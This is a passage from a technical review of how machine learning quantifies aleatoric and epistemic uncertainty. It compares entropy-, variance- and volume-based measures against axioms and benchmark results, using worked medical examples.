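- A2: EU is lowest for a Dirac measure and highest for a Q with infinite variance.
- A3: When θ is known, a larger variance of the outcome never means less AU.
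- A4: A mean-preserving spread of Q does not lower EU or TU (weak version), or raises them (strict version).
- A5: A location shift of Q leaves EU unchanged.

The axioms are numbered differently from those in the classification list. A4 now covers spreads, and a new A3 replaces the axiom on shifts towards the centre. A2 uses infinite variance instead of the uniform distribution.

The 2025 preprint assumes that the outcome follows an exponential family, a class that includes the Gaussian, Poisson and gamma distributions. The published version, Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026), uses a more general parametric formulation. The table gives the preprint's results.

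| Axiom | Entropy-based measures | Variance-based measures |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | EU satisfies it, AU and TU fail | satisfied |
| A1 | satisfied | fails |
| A2, lower bound | satisfied | satisfied |
| A2, upper bound | fails | satisfied if the outcome's mean is linear in a parameter |
| A3 | satisfied if variance and entropy rise and fall together in the parameters | satisfied |
| A4 | TU satisfies only the weak version | EU and TU fail the strict version |
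| A5 | fails | satisfied if the outcome's mean is linear in a parameter |

Variance fails A1 and the strict A4 because it does not measure uncertainty about σ. The second doctor does not know σ, yet EU is zero, and it stays at zero however far the belief about σ² spreads out. This happens because Alamri and colleagues derive the variance split from squared loss on the predicted mean, and that loss is the same whatever σ the doctor states.

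How much this matters depends on how large the disagreement about σ is. Kelen, Jung and Benczur, in *Quantification vs. Reduction*, found that uncertainty about the variance has almost no effect on log-likelihood scores. If the second doctor were choosing between 0.18 and 0.22 cm instead of 0.1 and 0.3, MI would be about 0.014 bits. But a threefold disagreement about σ produces more than half as much MI as the first doctor's uncertainty about the mean, and variance does not measure any of it.

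Entropy fails A5 because MI falls when the outcome is noisier, even if the uncertainty about μ is the same. Suppose the first doctor's σ² is 0.12 instead of 0.04, and the belief about μ is unchanged. Var(μ) stays at 0.04, but MI falls from 0.5 to 0.21 bits because one diameter now reveals less about μ.

Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, saw the same pattern when they shifted a uniform belief about σ² from [1, 2] to [2, 3]. EU fell under log loss and did not change under squared error. They expected every measure, including EU, to rise, so the intuition behind A5 is not universal, although they preferred no change to a fall.

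The condition in the last row of the table also limits what A5 means. A waiting time with an exponential distribution has rate λ and mean 1/λ. If the doctor thinks λ is 1 or 3, the variance of the mean is 0.111, and if both rates go up by 2 it drops to 0.004, so variance fails A5. Variance passes if the same family is described by its mean instead of its rate. The choice of parameters matters even for the Gaussian, where variance passes with μ and σ² but fails with μ/σ² and 1/(2σ²), the natural parameters in the theory of exponential families. In classification the parameters are the outcome probabilities, so this choice doesn't come up.

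Bülte and colleagues use an example with an uncertain rate λ to show that entropy-based EU can violate the upper bound of A2. A Pareto belief with infinite variance has an EU of 0.37 nats, while an inverse-gamma belief with finite variance has 0.52. One can equally take this example as an objection to the axiom. A doctor whose belief about μ follows a Cauchy distribution may be 50% sure of μ to within 0.001 cm, but the heavy tails make the variance infinite. Under A2, the doctor's EU must then be the highest possible, even though the doctor knows μ rather well.

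### Average predictions and average parameters

Bülte and colleagues define TU as the entropy of the average prediction, but their proofs use the entropy of P_θ̄, the distribution with the average parameters. The preprint's conclusion about A4 for entropy depends on this substitution. The two entropies are identical for class probabilities but not for a Gaussian. The first doctor's average parameters are μ = 3 and σ² = 0.04, so P_θ̄ has an entropy of −0.27 bits, which equals the doctor's AU, as if μ were known.

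They also compute EU as the average divergence from P_θ̄, which for a Gaussian is, in nats,

EU = ½ (ln E[σ²] − E[ln σ²] + Var(μ)/E[σ²]).

This gives the first doctor 0.72 bits instead of 0.50, and the second 0.37 instead of 0.27. With an uncertain mean, the shortcut also breaks the additive split, because −0.27 + 0.72 does not equal −0.27.

Most of the verdicts also hold under the exact formulas, but the one on A4 does not. Bülte and colleagues argue that TU satisfies the weak version because a spread leaves the average parameters unchanged. Suppose σ is 0.2 cm and the doctor's belief about μ is uniform between 1 and 5 cm. A spread then moves each candidate μ to 1 or 5 cm, with probabilities that keep its average value the same. The exact TU falls from 2.13 to 0.73 bits and MI from 2.4 bits to 1 bit, so both fail even the weak A4. Var(μ), by contrast, triples from 1.33 to 4 cm².

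This reverses the result for classification, because a spread of μ, unlike a spread of class probabilities, changes the average prediction. If there are two possible means, the doctor can learn which is right from one diameter, and the answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most 1 bit of information. The shortcut formula for EU does satisfy the strict A4 for a Gaussian, since a spread can only raise Var(μ) and lower E[ln σ²].

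Fishkov and colleagues also study the continuous ranked probability score, which integrates the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step function at the observed value. For a known Gaussian, the unavoidable loss is σ/√π, which is never negative and has the same unit as the outcome. Applying the loss-based recipe with the exact average prediction gives the first doctor an EU of 0.047 cm and the second 0.007 cm, so this measure is sensitive to uncertainty about σ. It still fails A5 because raising σ² to 0.12 lowers the first doctor's EU to 0.030 cm.

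The score belongs to the family of kernel scores, which compare outcomes using a chosen similarity function. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026) prove how that function's properties determine the behaviour of the resulting measure, such as its sensitivity to the tails.

### Volume instead of variance

*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* starts from a different kind of prediction. If a treatment either works or fails, the diameter may be close to 1 cm or close to 5 cm and almost never 3 cm. The mean is a poor prediction and the variance is large, although the likely diameters occupy two short ranges. A doctor may prefer to predict the mode, the value with the highest density. The loss-based recipe doesn't work for the mode, because C. Heinrich proved in 2014 that no loss function has the mode as its best prediction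 in general.

QUEST measures uncertainty by volume. The highest density region C_α contains the points where the density exceeds a threshold, set as high as possible while the region still holds a probability of at least 1 − α. Then

V_α(p) = volume of C_α, and IV(p) = ∫₀¹ V_α(p) dα.

The second quantity, the integrated volume, does not require choosing α. For a Gaussian with σ = 0.2 cm, V_0.1 is the width of the central 90% interval, 0.66 cm, and the integrated volume is 0.32 cm.

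If the density is flat within the region, log₂ V_α is the differential entropy of the part of the distribution inside the region. The volume V_α is never negative, unlike its logarithm, and cutting off the least likely outcomes limits the influence of the tails. AU is the volume for the true density of the outcome, and EU is the volume for q, the density of Q.

The QUEST axioms keep the numbering of Bülte and colleagues but no longer use variance to compare spread. One density is a levelling of another if it can be obtained by moving probability from denser places to less dense ones, without making the receiving places denser than the giving ones. Two densities are spread-equivalent if, for every threshold, the regions where they exceed it have equal volume. The new A2 requires that EU not decrease when q is levelled, and the new A3 requires that AU not decrease when the outcome's density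 is levelled. A0 is unchanged, and A1 requires only that EU be non-negative and equal zero for a Dirac measure.

AU and EU then satisfy A0 to A5 for every α, but they satisfy A4 only in its weak form, because some levellings affect only the least likely values, which V_α excludes. The integrated volume rises under every strict levelling, so it satisfies the strict A4.

### What QUEST gives up

A4 and A5 also have different meanings in QUEST, where a mean-preserving spread is a levelling that keeps the mean. Changing a uniform belief about μ between 1 and 5 cm to one on two narrow ranges near the ends no longer counts as a spread, because it makes the belief denser. A location shift is any change between spread-equivalent densities with different means. Replacing a uniform belief about μ on [2, 4] with one on [1, 2] and [5, 6] is therefore a location shift, so A5 requires equal EU even though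 the variance rises from 0.33 to 4.08 cm². Variance satisfies A5 for ordinary shifts but fails this version.

*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* argues that the approach of Bülte and colleagues is circular, since ordering beliefs by variance almost guarantees that variance-based measures pass. A similar objection applies to QUEST. Its central lemma shows that a levelling never reduces the volume of a highest density region, for any α, so volume is bound to agree with the way the axioms order beliefs. A defender of QUEST can reply that levelling is based on closeness to a uniform density rather than on volume, but a hospital that cares how far apart the candidate means are has no reason to accept that idea of spread.

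Volume can also be zero when there is ignorance. Like the vertex mixture, an ensemble treated as a finite list of predictions has an EU of zero. A doctor who knows μ but has a continuous belief about σ² also has an EU of zero, because a line in the plane of μ and σ² has no area. When both parameters are uncertain, the area is in cubic centimetres while AU is in centimetres, so one cannot add or compare them. The ranking of beliefs can also depend on the choice of parameter. A uniform belief about σ² on [0.10, 0.115] has a larger volume than one on [0.01, 0.02], but the order reverses if the doctor describes the same beliefs by σ. Exact MI does not have this problem, since it depends only on the predicted distributions.

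In its simplest form, TU is V_α(p\*)/(1 − d) instead of a sum. Here p\* is the true density and d is the total variation distance between p\* and the average prediction, each restricted to its own highest density region. Suppose the true μ is 3 cm, σ is 0.2 cm, and a doctor is certain that μ is 4 cm. The two 90% regions do not overlap, so TU is infinite, while EU is zero. If the doctor becomes less certain and the regions start to overlap, TU becomes finite. TU therefore fails even the weak A4. The paper defends this failure by arguing that TU should be lower for beliefs closer to the truth.

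The drawback is that computing AU or TU requires knowing the true density, p\*. In the paper's experiments, ensembles of ten models predicted the mode in three simulated problems, and each measure of TU was used to choose which predictions to keep. With p\* known, integrated volume did better than variance and differential entropy on all three problems. When the most likely member of the ensemble replaced p\*, integrated volume fell behind on the two problems with a single peak and kept only a slight lead on the one with two peaks.

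## What the choice of measure changes in practice

The axioms concern how a measure responds to a given Q. In an experiment, Q comes from a trained model, so an implausible EU value can be due to either the measure or the model.

### One measure, two learners

Wimmer and colleagues ran experiments to show that the entropy-based measures behave poorly in practice. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), which each have ten classes. One learner was an ensemble of ten networks. For the other, they used a Laplace approximation: they trained a single network, fitted a Gaussian distribution around its weights and drew ten networks from that distribution. They averaged each measure over the test images and scaled it so that the highest possible entropy equals 1.

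In one experiment, they added noise by shrinking the images. At 5% of the original resolution, an image is only a pixel or two wide.

| Images at 5% resolution | Learner | TU | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ensemble | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.006 |
| MNIST | Laplace | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR10 | Ensemble | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.039 |
| CIFAR10 | Laplace | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.005 |

The formulas are the same in every row, so the differences between the learners come entirely from Q. These differences are also inconsistent across datasets, since the Laplace approximation gives about 85 times as much EU as the ensemble on MNIST but only an eighth as much on CIFAR10.

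The ensemble's low EU looks reasonable, although Wimmer and colleagues expected EU to rise somewhat with noise and found it odd that it stayed so low while the ensemble's accuracy collapsed. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and an input of a few pixels leaves little to learn. A model trained on that much data should estimate the class probabilities for such inputs quite well, so nearly all of its uncertainty should be aleatoric. The Laplace approximation's EU of 0.47, by contrast, seems to come from a Gaussian that is too wide.

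They saw the same split on simulated images. The ensemble and the Laplace approximation both had to tell upright rectangles from wide ones, and the test rectangles gradually became squares. The ensemble mainly raised AU, as one would hope for a borderline shape, but the Laplace approximation mainly raised EU. When the test images were irregular polygons, which neither learner had seen in training, the Laplace approximation raised almost only EU, while the ensemble raised both.

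The measures also depend on the number of draws from Q. Wimmer and colleagues recomputed them for every group of five among the ten networks. With 1% of the MNIST training images, the EU of the Laplace approximation was 0.77 for all ten networks but averaged only 0.58 for groups of five. Variance also shrinks with fewer draws, but by a known factor, so the average for groups of five is always 8/9 of the value for all ten. A hospital therefore cannot compare EU between ensembles of different sizes without a correction.

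### Does aleatoric uncertainty fall or rise with more data?

More training data should reduce EU and leave the true AU unchanged. Wimmer and colleagues trained both learners on 1% to 100% of the images. On CIFAR10, the ensemble's EU fell from 0.23 to 0.07, but its AU fell further, from 0.71 to 0.05. AU fell in all four combinations of learner and dataset except the Laplace approximation on MNIST, where it never exceeded 0.07.

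Part of this is due to the measure. Under a uniform belief over ten classes, aleatoric uncertainty (AU) makes up 84% of total uncertainty with entropy and 91% with variance, so replacing entropy with variance would not help. A clear photograph has a true AU close to zero, so a learner that starts from the uniform belief must lower its estimate of AU as it learns.

The direction also depends on the training schedule. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues also found that AU estimates on CIFAR10 usually rose as they increased the training data from 1% to 100%. They used more passes through the data for smaller datasets, because their models otherwise learned too little. Wimmer and colleagues allowed at most 200 passes and ended training earlier if the loss on held-out images stopped improving. A network that has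 made few updates tends to give fairly even predictions, which have high entropy. One that has gone through the same few images thousands of times tends to be overconfident, so its AU is low when the dataset is small. The different schedules probably explain why the papers disagree.

De Jong and colleagues propose two requirements for separating aleatoric uncertainty (AU) from epistemic uncertainty (EU). Consistency means that an estimate of AU should follow the true AU, and orthogonality means that it should not change when only the true EU changes. The same requirements apply to estimates of EU, with the roles reversed. Consistency alone is too weak, because total uncertainty rises with both AU and EU and would pass as an estimate of either.

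Nobody can observe the true amounts of epistemic uncertainty (EU) and aleatoric uncertainty (AU), so one study changed them one at a time. It varied the size of the training set to change EU and shuffled some of the training labels to change AU, and used the resulting loss of accuracy to indicate how much the true uncertainty had changed. On four datasets, mutual information (MI) rose and fell with EU as it should and reacted only slightly to shuffled labels. The average entropy was a less reliable estimate of AU because it also changed with EU, with a correlation of about 0.6. The results were similar for an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet. MI met both requirements, tracking EU and staying largely unaffected by AU, but the AU estimate failed the second requirement, orthogonality, because it changed with EU.

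This qualifies an earlier, more pessimistic result. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested many methods on ImageNet and concluded that none gives separate estimates of AU and EU in practice. De Jong and colleagues cite that paper's correlations between the two estimates, which are at least 0.78 on ImageNet and 0.88 on CIFAR10. They reply that if blurred photographs also tend to show unfamiliar objects, the true AU and EU are correlated, and good estimates of them must be correlated too.

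Training may also affect the separation of EU and AU. Toure and Stephens shuffled between 10% and 50% of the CIFAR10 training labels and compared the relative changes in EU and AU. For a Bayesian network trained as a whole, MI changed by at most 0.04% for each 1% change in AU. When they added a Bayesian final part to a pretrained network and kept the rest frozen, MI changed by between 0.74% and 1.83%. They attribute the difference to the training method, but the frozen network also had a different architecture, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

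### Recognising unfamiliar images

A common test of EU is whether it is higher for inputs unlike the training data. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher EU than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

In the label-wise paper, Sale and colleagues used this test with ensembles of five networks. Variance satisfies A5 and the strict A4 for AU, while MI and its companion measure of AU satisfy neither, so one might expect variance to do better. The table compares Sale and colleagues' scores with those from later papers that used some of the same images. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers.

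| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Source of Q | MI | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | Sale and colleagues, ensemble | 0.895 | 0.882 |
| FashionMNIST, KMNIST | Sale and colleagues, ensemble | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| FashionMNIST, KMNIST | Toure and Stephens, Bayesian network | 0.724 | 0.710 |
| CIFAR10, SVHN | Sale and colleagues, ensemble | 0.760 | 0.761 |
| CIFAR10, SVHN | Hofman and colleagues (2025), ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 |
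| CIFAR10, SVHN | Wang and colleagues, average of six methods | 0.766 | 0.769 |

MI and variance never differ by more than 0.014 in the table. In the experiments by Sale and colleagues, the differences for MNIST and SVHN are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which is about 0.02. For KMNIST the runs vary by only about 0.005, and MI is ahead by 0.010. Variance therefore brought no clear gain over MI, even though it satisfies the axioms better. Changing the learner had a much larger effect. With MI, the score for KMNIST is 0.969 with one learner and 0.724 with another.

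Sale and colleagues also report scores close to 1 for CIFAR10.2, a newer collection of photographs of the same ten kinds of object. Scores this close to the maximum can't differ much, so they are of little use for comparing the measures. Because the two collections have such similar content, the high scores may also reflect some technical difference between them.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10 and tested them on three unfamiliar datasets. They obtained Q from an ensemble, from a Laplace approximation and from dropout, which switches off random parts of one network for each prediction. MI scored highest in all nine combinations of method and dataset, but only 0.004 to 0.013 above variance. The zero-one measure scored 0.037 to 0.134 below MI. It is zero whenever all the candidates agree on the most likely label, so it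 misses images on which they agree but differ widely in confidence.

The differences are larger beyond these three losses. Wang and colleagues compared six measures of EU on the same predictions, treating them either as equally likely candidates or as the basis of a credal set. They used six kinds of model and repeated each experiment ten times. For CIFAR10 against SVHN, the Wasserstein measure scored 0.817 and the generalised Hartley measure 0.830, compared with 0.766 for MI. The entropy difference, the most common credal measure, scored 0.780 and came last on both tests with photographs of ships.

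Wang and colleagues suggest that the Wasserstein measure may do well because it satisfies more of the theoretical requirements. The axiom results do not support this explanation. Variance satisfies the strict A3, which the Wasserstein measure fails, yet variance scored lower on all eight benchmarks in their main results.

### When two measures can rank cases differently

AUROC depends only on the order in which a measure ranks the cases, so two measures get the same score whenever one is an increasing function of the other. For two classes, label-wise entropy is twice MI, so no ranking test can distinguish them. The Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision both equal the width of the interval with two classes, so they had identical average scores on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images that Wang and colleagues used as a two-class problem.

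The choice of measure can change rankings by TU in even fewer cases. With two classes, entropy, variance and zero-one loss all rank patients by how close the average prediction is to 0.5, so the rankings can differ only with three or more classes. Suppose the average probabilities of three diagnoses are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one patient, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another. Entropy is higher for the second patient (1.37 bits against 1), but the error rate is higher for the first (50% against 40%).

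MI and variance can rank two patients differently even with two classes. When the candidates lie close together, MI is roughly proportional to the variance divided by θ̄(1 − θ̄), where θ̄ is the average prediction. This divisor is 0.25 for a patient whose average is 0.5 and 0.09 for one whose average is 0.1. The two measures rank these patients differently only if the first patient's variance is between 1 and about 2.8 times the second's.

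This helps explain the near ties on unfamiliar images. In the FashionMNIST experiment by Toure and Stephens, the average EU of the unfamiliar images was 5.9 times that of the familiar ones under both measures. With a gap that large, many pairs of images will keep the same order under either measure. The choice of measure matters more when cases have similar variance but very different average predictions, as happens with rare classes.

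### Choosing which cases to refuse

In selective prediction, a classifier refuses the cases it is most uncertain about and passes them to a person. The performance score is the average loss on the remaining cases, averaged over all possible numbers of refusals. Hofman and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper which order of refusal is best for this score.

Suppose a hospital has three patients with expected error rates of 10%, 20% and 40%. It keeps one patient, then two, then all three, averages the error rate each time, and takes the mean of the three averages as its score. The first patient kept counts in all three averages, with a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 in their sum. The second has a weight of 1/2 + 1/3, and the third has a weight of 1/3. The score is therefore lowest when the patients with the lowest expected error are kept first. That order gives a score of 16%, whereas the reverse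 order gives 31%.

If Q is accurate and the classifier outputs the average prediction, the expected loss for a patient equals TU under the same loss. So a hospital that counts wrong diagnoses should use the TU of zero-one loss to decide which patients the classifier should not diagnose, and one that scores probabilities by log loss should use entropy. Hofman and colleagues found the same pattern with a random forest on a dataset of forest types, where the matching loss gave the best order for rejecting cases under each of three scores.

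EU is the wrong criterion for deciding when to refuse a prediction. Diagnosing a patient with the well-studied disease involves no EU, because the doctor knows that θ = 0.5, but any diagnosis will be wrong half the time. Many papers, including one by Wang and colleagues, nevertheless use refusal to compare measures of EU. On CIFAR10, the six measures in that paper gave average accuracies between 97.6% and 98.2%, so the test barely separated them.

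Even a perfect match between losses may help little if a simple model already ranks the cases well. In *probly*, Hofman and colleagues compared many methods on ImageNet using total uncertainty as the criterion, and found an ordinary single network hard to beat. The methods that did beat it included some that use second-order distributions and some that use credal sets.

### Choosing what to label

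In active learning, a learner repeatedly chooses new cases for an expert to label. EU seems the natural criterion, since it is the uncertainty that more data can reduce. Hofman and colleagues (2025) compared three measures of EU on handwritten digits and medical images, using dropout to obtain Q. The zero-one measure needed the fewest labels to reach a given error rate, although it had been the worst at recognising unfamiliar images. Their explanation is that it selects cases where the candidates differ in their most likely label. MI and variance also select cases where the candidates share a most likely label but give it different probabilities, and labelling these rarely changes the diagnosis.

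This comparison covered only measures of EU. The later *probly* benchmark, which shares several authors, also included TU. It used CIFAR10 and two tabular datasets, starting with 1,000 labelled cases and adding more over nine or ten rounds. TU consistently beat EU on the tabular data and did at least as well on CIFAR10. On the tabular data, most of the methods did no better than an ordinary network given randomly chosen records.

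On CIFAR10, ensembles did better than a single network, but mostly because they were better classifiers. Even when the cases to label were chosen at random, ensembles matched a single network that used margin sampling, which picks cases where the two most likely classes have similar probabilities. Hofman and colleagues suggest that high aleatoric uncertainty marks the boundary between classes, where labels are useful. They add that the estimates of epistemic uncertainty may have been poor.

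There is better evidence that EU can identify which class needs data. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble on a small part of CIFAR10, found the class with the highest EU and replaced some of its training images with new ones. They repeated this in each later round of training. EU fell by 58% for the selected class and by 37% on average for the others. On FashionMNIST the reductions were 79% and 39%. But the selected class started with the highest EU, so its EU could fall the most, and they didn't compare the result with replacing images in a randomly chosen class.

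### Rare and dangerous classes

Toure and Stephens tested their per-class measure C_k, the variance of a class probability divided by twice its mean, on diabetic eye disease. They pooled 39,970 photographs of the retina and sorted them into four grades, two of which require treatment. A Bayesian network made 30 random predictions for each photograph, and they used an uncertainty score to choose which photographs to refer to a person. Among the serious cases that were not referred, they measured the share that the network wrongly classified as safe. The area under the curve of this share against the fraction of all photographs not referred summarises the risk, and a smaller area is better.

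| Score used for referral | Area under the risk curve | Serious cases missed when the network keeps 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest C_k of the two serious grades | 0.285 | 30.2% |
| MI | 0.436 | 33.9% |
| Variance, all grades | 0.457 | 34.1% |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.604 | 40.1% |
| Variance, serious grades only | 0.650 | 40.9% |

Toure and Stephens report that C_k reduces the risk by 34.7% compared with MI and by 56.2% compared with the variance of the serious grades only. Variance over all grades did almost as well as MI. In the more practical setting where the network keeps 80% of the photographs, C_k reduces missed cases by 11% compared with MI.

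Variance works poorly for the serious grades because they are rare. The most serious grade has an average probability of about 0.06, so its variance cannot exceed 0.056. A referral rule based on this variance tends to refer eyes for which a serious grade already has a middling probability. It tends not to refer eyes for which that probability is low, which the network is likely to classify as safe.

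The advantage over MI seems to depend on both the weighting by 1/θ̄_k and the restriction to serious grades. When C_k is summed over all grades instead, it ranks the photographs almost exactly as MI does, with a rank correlation of 0.998. Computing MI separately for the serious grades and adding the results, which leaves out the weighting, gives an area of 0.452, slightly worse than ordinary MI.

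The advantage of C_k also depends on the learner. When Toure and Stephens obtained Q from dropout, the area was nearly the same for C_k (0.419) and MI (0.425). Another of their measures had the best (lowest) area, 0.197. This measure is high when the random predictions move probability back and forth between a safe grade and a serious one. It had scored 0.416 with the Bayesian network, far behind C_k, but it was also the best with an ensemble of five networks, at 0.223 compared with 0.390 for C_k. Toure and Stephens conclude that the quality of Q affects the results at least as much as the choice of measure.

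### What to check before relying on a measure

A practitioner should choose a measure based on the decision it will inform. If a hospital wants its model to refuse uncertain cases, it should use total uncertainty under the loss it cares about. For choosing which cases to label, it is worth testing epistemic uncertainty against total uncertainty and random choice. If some mistakes are much worse than others, the hospital should count the serious ones separately rather than rely on overall accuracy.

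Comparing measures on the same predictions takes almost no extra work, because it needs no new training. If two measures rank the hospital's cases in nearly the same order, the choice between them hardly matters for referral. If they don't, a doctor can look at the cases whose rank changes most, which will often be patients with a small probability of a rare disease.

Checking how much the results depend on Q takes more work, but the experiments suggest that it matters more. One can train both an ensemble and a dropout model and see whether the preferred measure stays the same. Accuracy and calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, belong in the same comparison. Wimmer and colleagues found that giving each tree in a random forest more capacity reduced the AU estimate considerably while accuracy stayed fairly stable, so looking only at accuracy would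 have missed the change.

One dataset is not enough to test whether a measure detects unfamiliar inputs. A measure may detect images from a new scanner but miss images of an organ that was not in the training data, or the reverse.

AU can sometimes be checked directly. Some datasets record many annotators' labels for each image, and the *probly* benchmark uses their vote shares to approximate the true θ. If half the annotators call an image a cat and half a dog, its AU under entropy should be close to 1 bit. A hospital could ask ten specialists to read the same hundred scans and compare the spread of their diagnoses with the model's AU estimates. This comparison is valid only if the specialists disagree because the scans are ambiguous, not because their skill differs.

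## Should measures be judged by axioms or derived from a loss?

If the best measure depends on the decision, it may be a mistake to start from axioms that every measure must satisfy. Alamri and colleagues argue that the measures of AU and EU follow by algebra once a practitioner has chosen a loss and decided which predictor to deploy, so they are not "primitives" that need axioms to justify them.

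### Scoring the truth against a model

Alamri and colleagues start from subjective risk, an idea from Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage's decision theory. A forecast's ordinary risk is its expected loss on real outcomes, while its subjective risk is its expected loss on outcomes drawn from a model. Alamri and colleagues draw an outcome from a model's prediction and score the true probabilities against it. The loss is high if the model often produces outcomes that are improbable in reality.

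Suppose two networks give the patient a probability of 0.1, two give 0.9, and the true θ is 0.2. Under log loss, the truth loses 2.32 bits when the imaginary patient is ill and 0.32 bits when the patient is healthy. The expected loss is 2.12 bits for a network at 0.9 and 0.52 bits for one at 0.1, which averages 1.32 bits. If θ\* is the true distribution, then

E[−Σ θ_y log₂ θ\*_y] = KL(θ̄‖θ\*) + I(Y;Θ) + H(Y|Θ).

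The left side is linear in θ, so it equals −Σ θ̄_y log₂ θ\*_y. This is the divergence of θ̄ from the truth plus the entropy of θ̄, and the entropy of θ̄ is the sum of MI and the average entropy. In the example, the divergence is 0.32 bits, MI is 0.53 bits and the average entropy is 0.47 bits.

Alamri and colleagues prove that every strictly proper loss gives a split of this kind, into a bias, a variance between models and a generalized entropy. The generalized entropy is the loss a forecaster would still expect if the model were right. The variance is EU, and the generalized entropy is AU. An axiom about EU therefore constrains the loss, and anyone who rejects MI because it fails A5 is in effect rejecting log loss.

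The algebra is correct, but the truth, θ\*, appears only in the bias term. Replacing θ\* with the average prediction removes the bias and leaves TU, exactly as in the recipe that treats uncertainty as unavoidable loss. Subjective risk therefore adds a bias term but gives no new reason to accept the other two terms.

Alamri and colleagues also appeal to Savage, who showed that people whose choices satisfy seven postulates act as if they were minimising subjective risk. But Savage's theorem is about actions that a person can choose, and someone who doesn't know the truth can't choose to announce it. Alamri and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from Savage by using subjective risk to evaluate models.

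For that purpose, the total can be misleading. If the true θ is 0.3, a model that correctly gives 0.3 has a subjective risk of 0.88 bits, while a model that wrongly rules out illness has only 0.51 bits. The bias ranks the two models correctly, at 0 and 0.51 bits, but computing it requires the true θ.

Reading the axioms as constraints on the loss works well for the strict A3, which requires the loss to be strictly proper, and for A5, which selects squared loss. It works less well for A2, because under any proper loss the vertex mixture has at least as much EU as the uniform belief. The two are equal only if the convex function G is linear over the whole simplex, which makes EU zero for every Q. Changing the loss therefore doesn't help, and supporters of A2 need a measure from outside the loss-based family.

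### Deploying one network or the average

Alamri and colleagues use an ensemble to show that the same quantity can be epistemic or aleatoric. If the hospital will deploy one of the four networks but has not decided which, the 0.53 bits of disagreement count as EU because they come from an unresolved choice between models. If the hospital instead deploys the average of all four, no choice remains. The average is 0.5, and its entropy of 1 bit conventionally counts as aleatoric. The subjective risk is 1.32 bits in both cases, but in the second the entropy includes the 0.53 bits of disagreement.

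A further decomposition also averages over possible training sets, and there the disagreement has a minus sign. Alamri and colleagues call it diversity and say one would like to increase it. But the formula also includes the entropy of the average prediction, which contains the same disagreement with a plus sign, so the two cancel. Under subjective risk, an ensemble always does exactly as well as its members do on average. Diversity does help under ordinary log loss, where the average prediction's loss is never higher than the members' mean loss and is usually lower.

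The example shows that a formula does not measure EU by itself, but it doesn't show that ignorance depends on what the hospital deploys. Averaging the networks gives the doctor no information about θ, and a hundred more cases could still move the prediction from 0.5 to 0.1. EU is zero for the deployed average only because a single probability cannot represent EU.

### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, also start from a loss, but their measure doesn't depend on the truth. They define a model's uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under the model's own beliefs. The measure then follows from the decision-maker's preferences rather than from an arbitrary choice, so two people who face different decisions may need different measures.

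Suppose one doctor must name the more likely outcome, and another must decide whether to prescribe a drug. Prescribing has a loss of 0.2 whether or not the patient is ill, and leaving an ill patient untreated has a loss of 1. If the second doctor knew θ, the lowest expected loss would be the smaller of θ and 0.2. The table gives the expected reduction in loss from learning θ, which is the EU for each decision.

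| Decision | Uniform on [0.3, 0.7] | Uniform on [0, 0.4] |
|---|---|---|
| Name the more likely outcome | 0.1 | 0 |
| Prescribe the drug or not | 0 | 0.05 |

The doctors rank the two beliefs in opposite orders, and both are right. Learning θ helps the first doctor only if the belief allows values of θ on both sides of 0.5, and the second only if it allows values on both sides of 0.2. A5 requires the two beliefs to have equal EU, which is wrong for both decisions. This is the best argument for deriving measures from a loss.

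Bickford Smith and colleagues define reducible uncertainty as the amount by which uncertainty is expected to fall once the learner has seen future data. This definition requires a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting data. In their account, MI is only an estimate of the long-run fall in entropy, and it can be a poor one. For the new disease, MI is 0.28 bits, but unlimited data will not lower the entropy at all if the true θ is 0.5, and will lower it by 0.71 bits if the true θ is 0.05.

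They also cite Wimmer and colleagues' experiments with small training sets, in which assuming that more data could remove all of the entropy would have been more accurate than relying on MI.

Yet selecting new data by MI worked better than selecting it by entropy in Bickford Smith and colleagues' own comparisons. They suggest that MI better estimates how much the next observation will reveal about a model's parameters, which matters more when a learner requests a few labels at a time. They do not claim that this holds in general, and TU did at least as well as EU in the *probly* benchmark.

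### Is the distinction well defined?

Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the aleatoric–epistemic distinction. They argue that researchers need more than its two concepts. They find that researchers use "aleatoric" for the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data, the average entropy of the candidates and the entropy that would remain after unlimited data. These quantities are equal only in special cases.

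Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, find a similar conflict over EU. The vertex mixture has the maximum EU if EU means disagreement, but almost none if EU means the number of models that still fit the data. They say that the axioms of Wimmer and colleagues imply the low value, whichever formula is used. But A2 and the weak A3 together give the vertex mixture the maximum EU, and only the intuition behind A2 implies the low value.

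Calling aleatoric uncertainty (AU) "irreducible" is ambiguous when the model family is too simple. Suppose a disease strikes exactly the carriers of a gene variant. The variant is in the patient's record, but the hospital's networks cannot use it, so they all predict a probability of 0.5. Measured AU is 1 bit and measured epistemic uncertainty is zero, and more cases will not change either value. The AU value is correct if AU means the uncertainty that remains for the best model in the family, but the true value is zero if AU means chance given the record.

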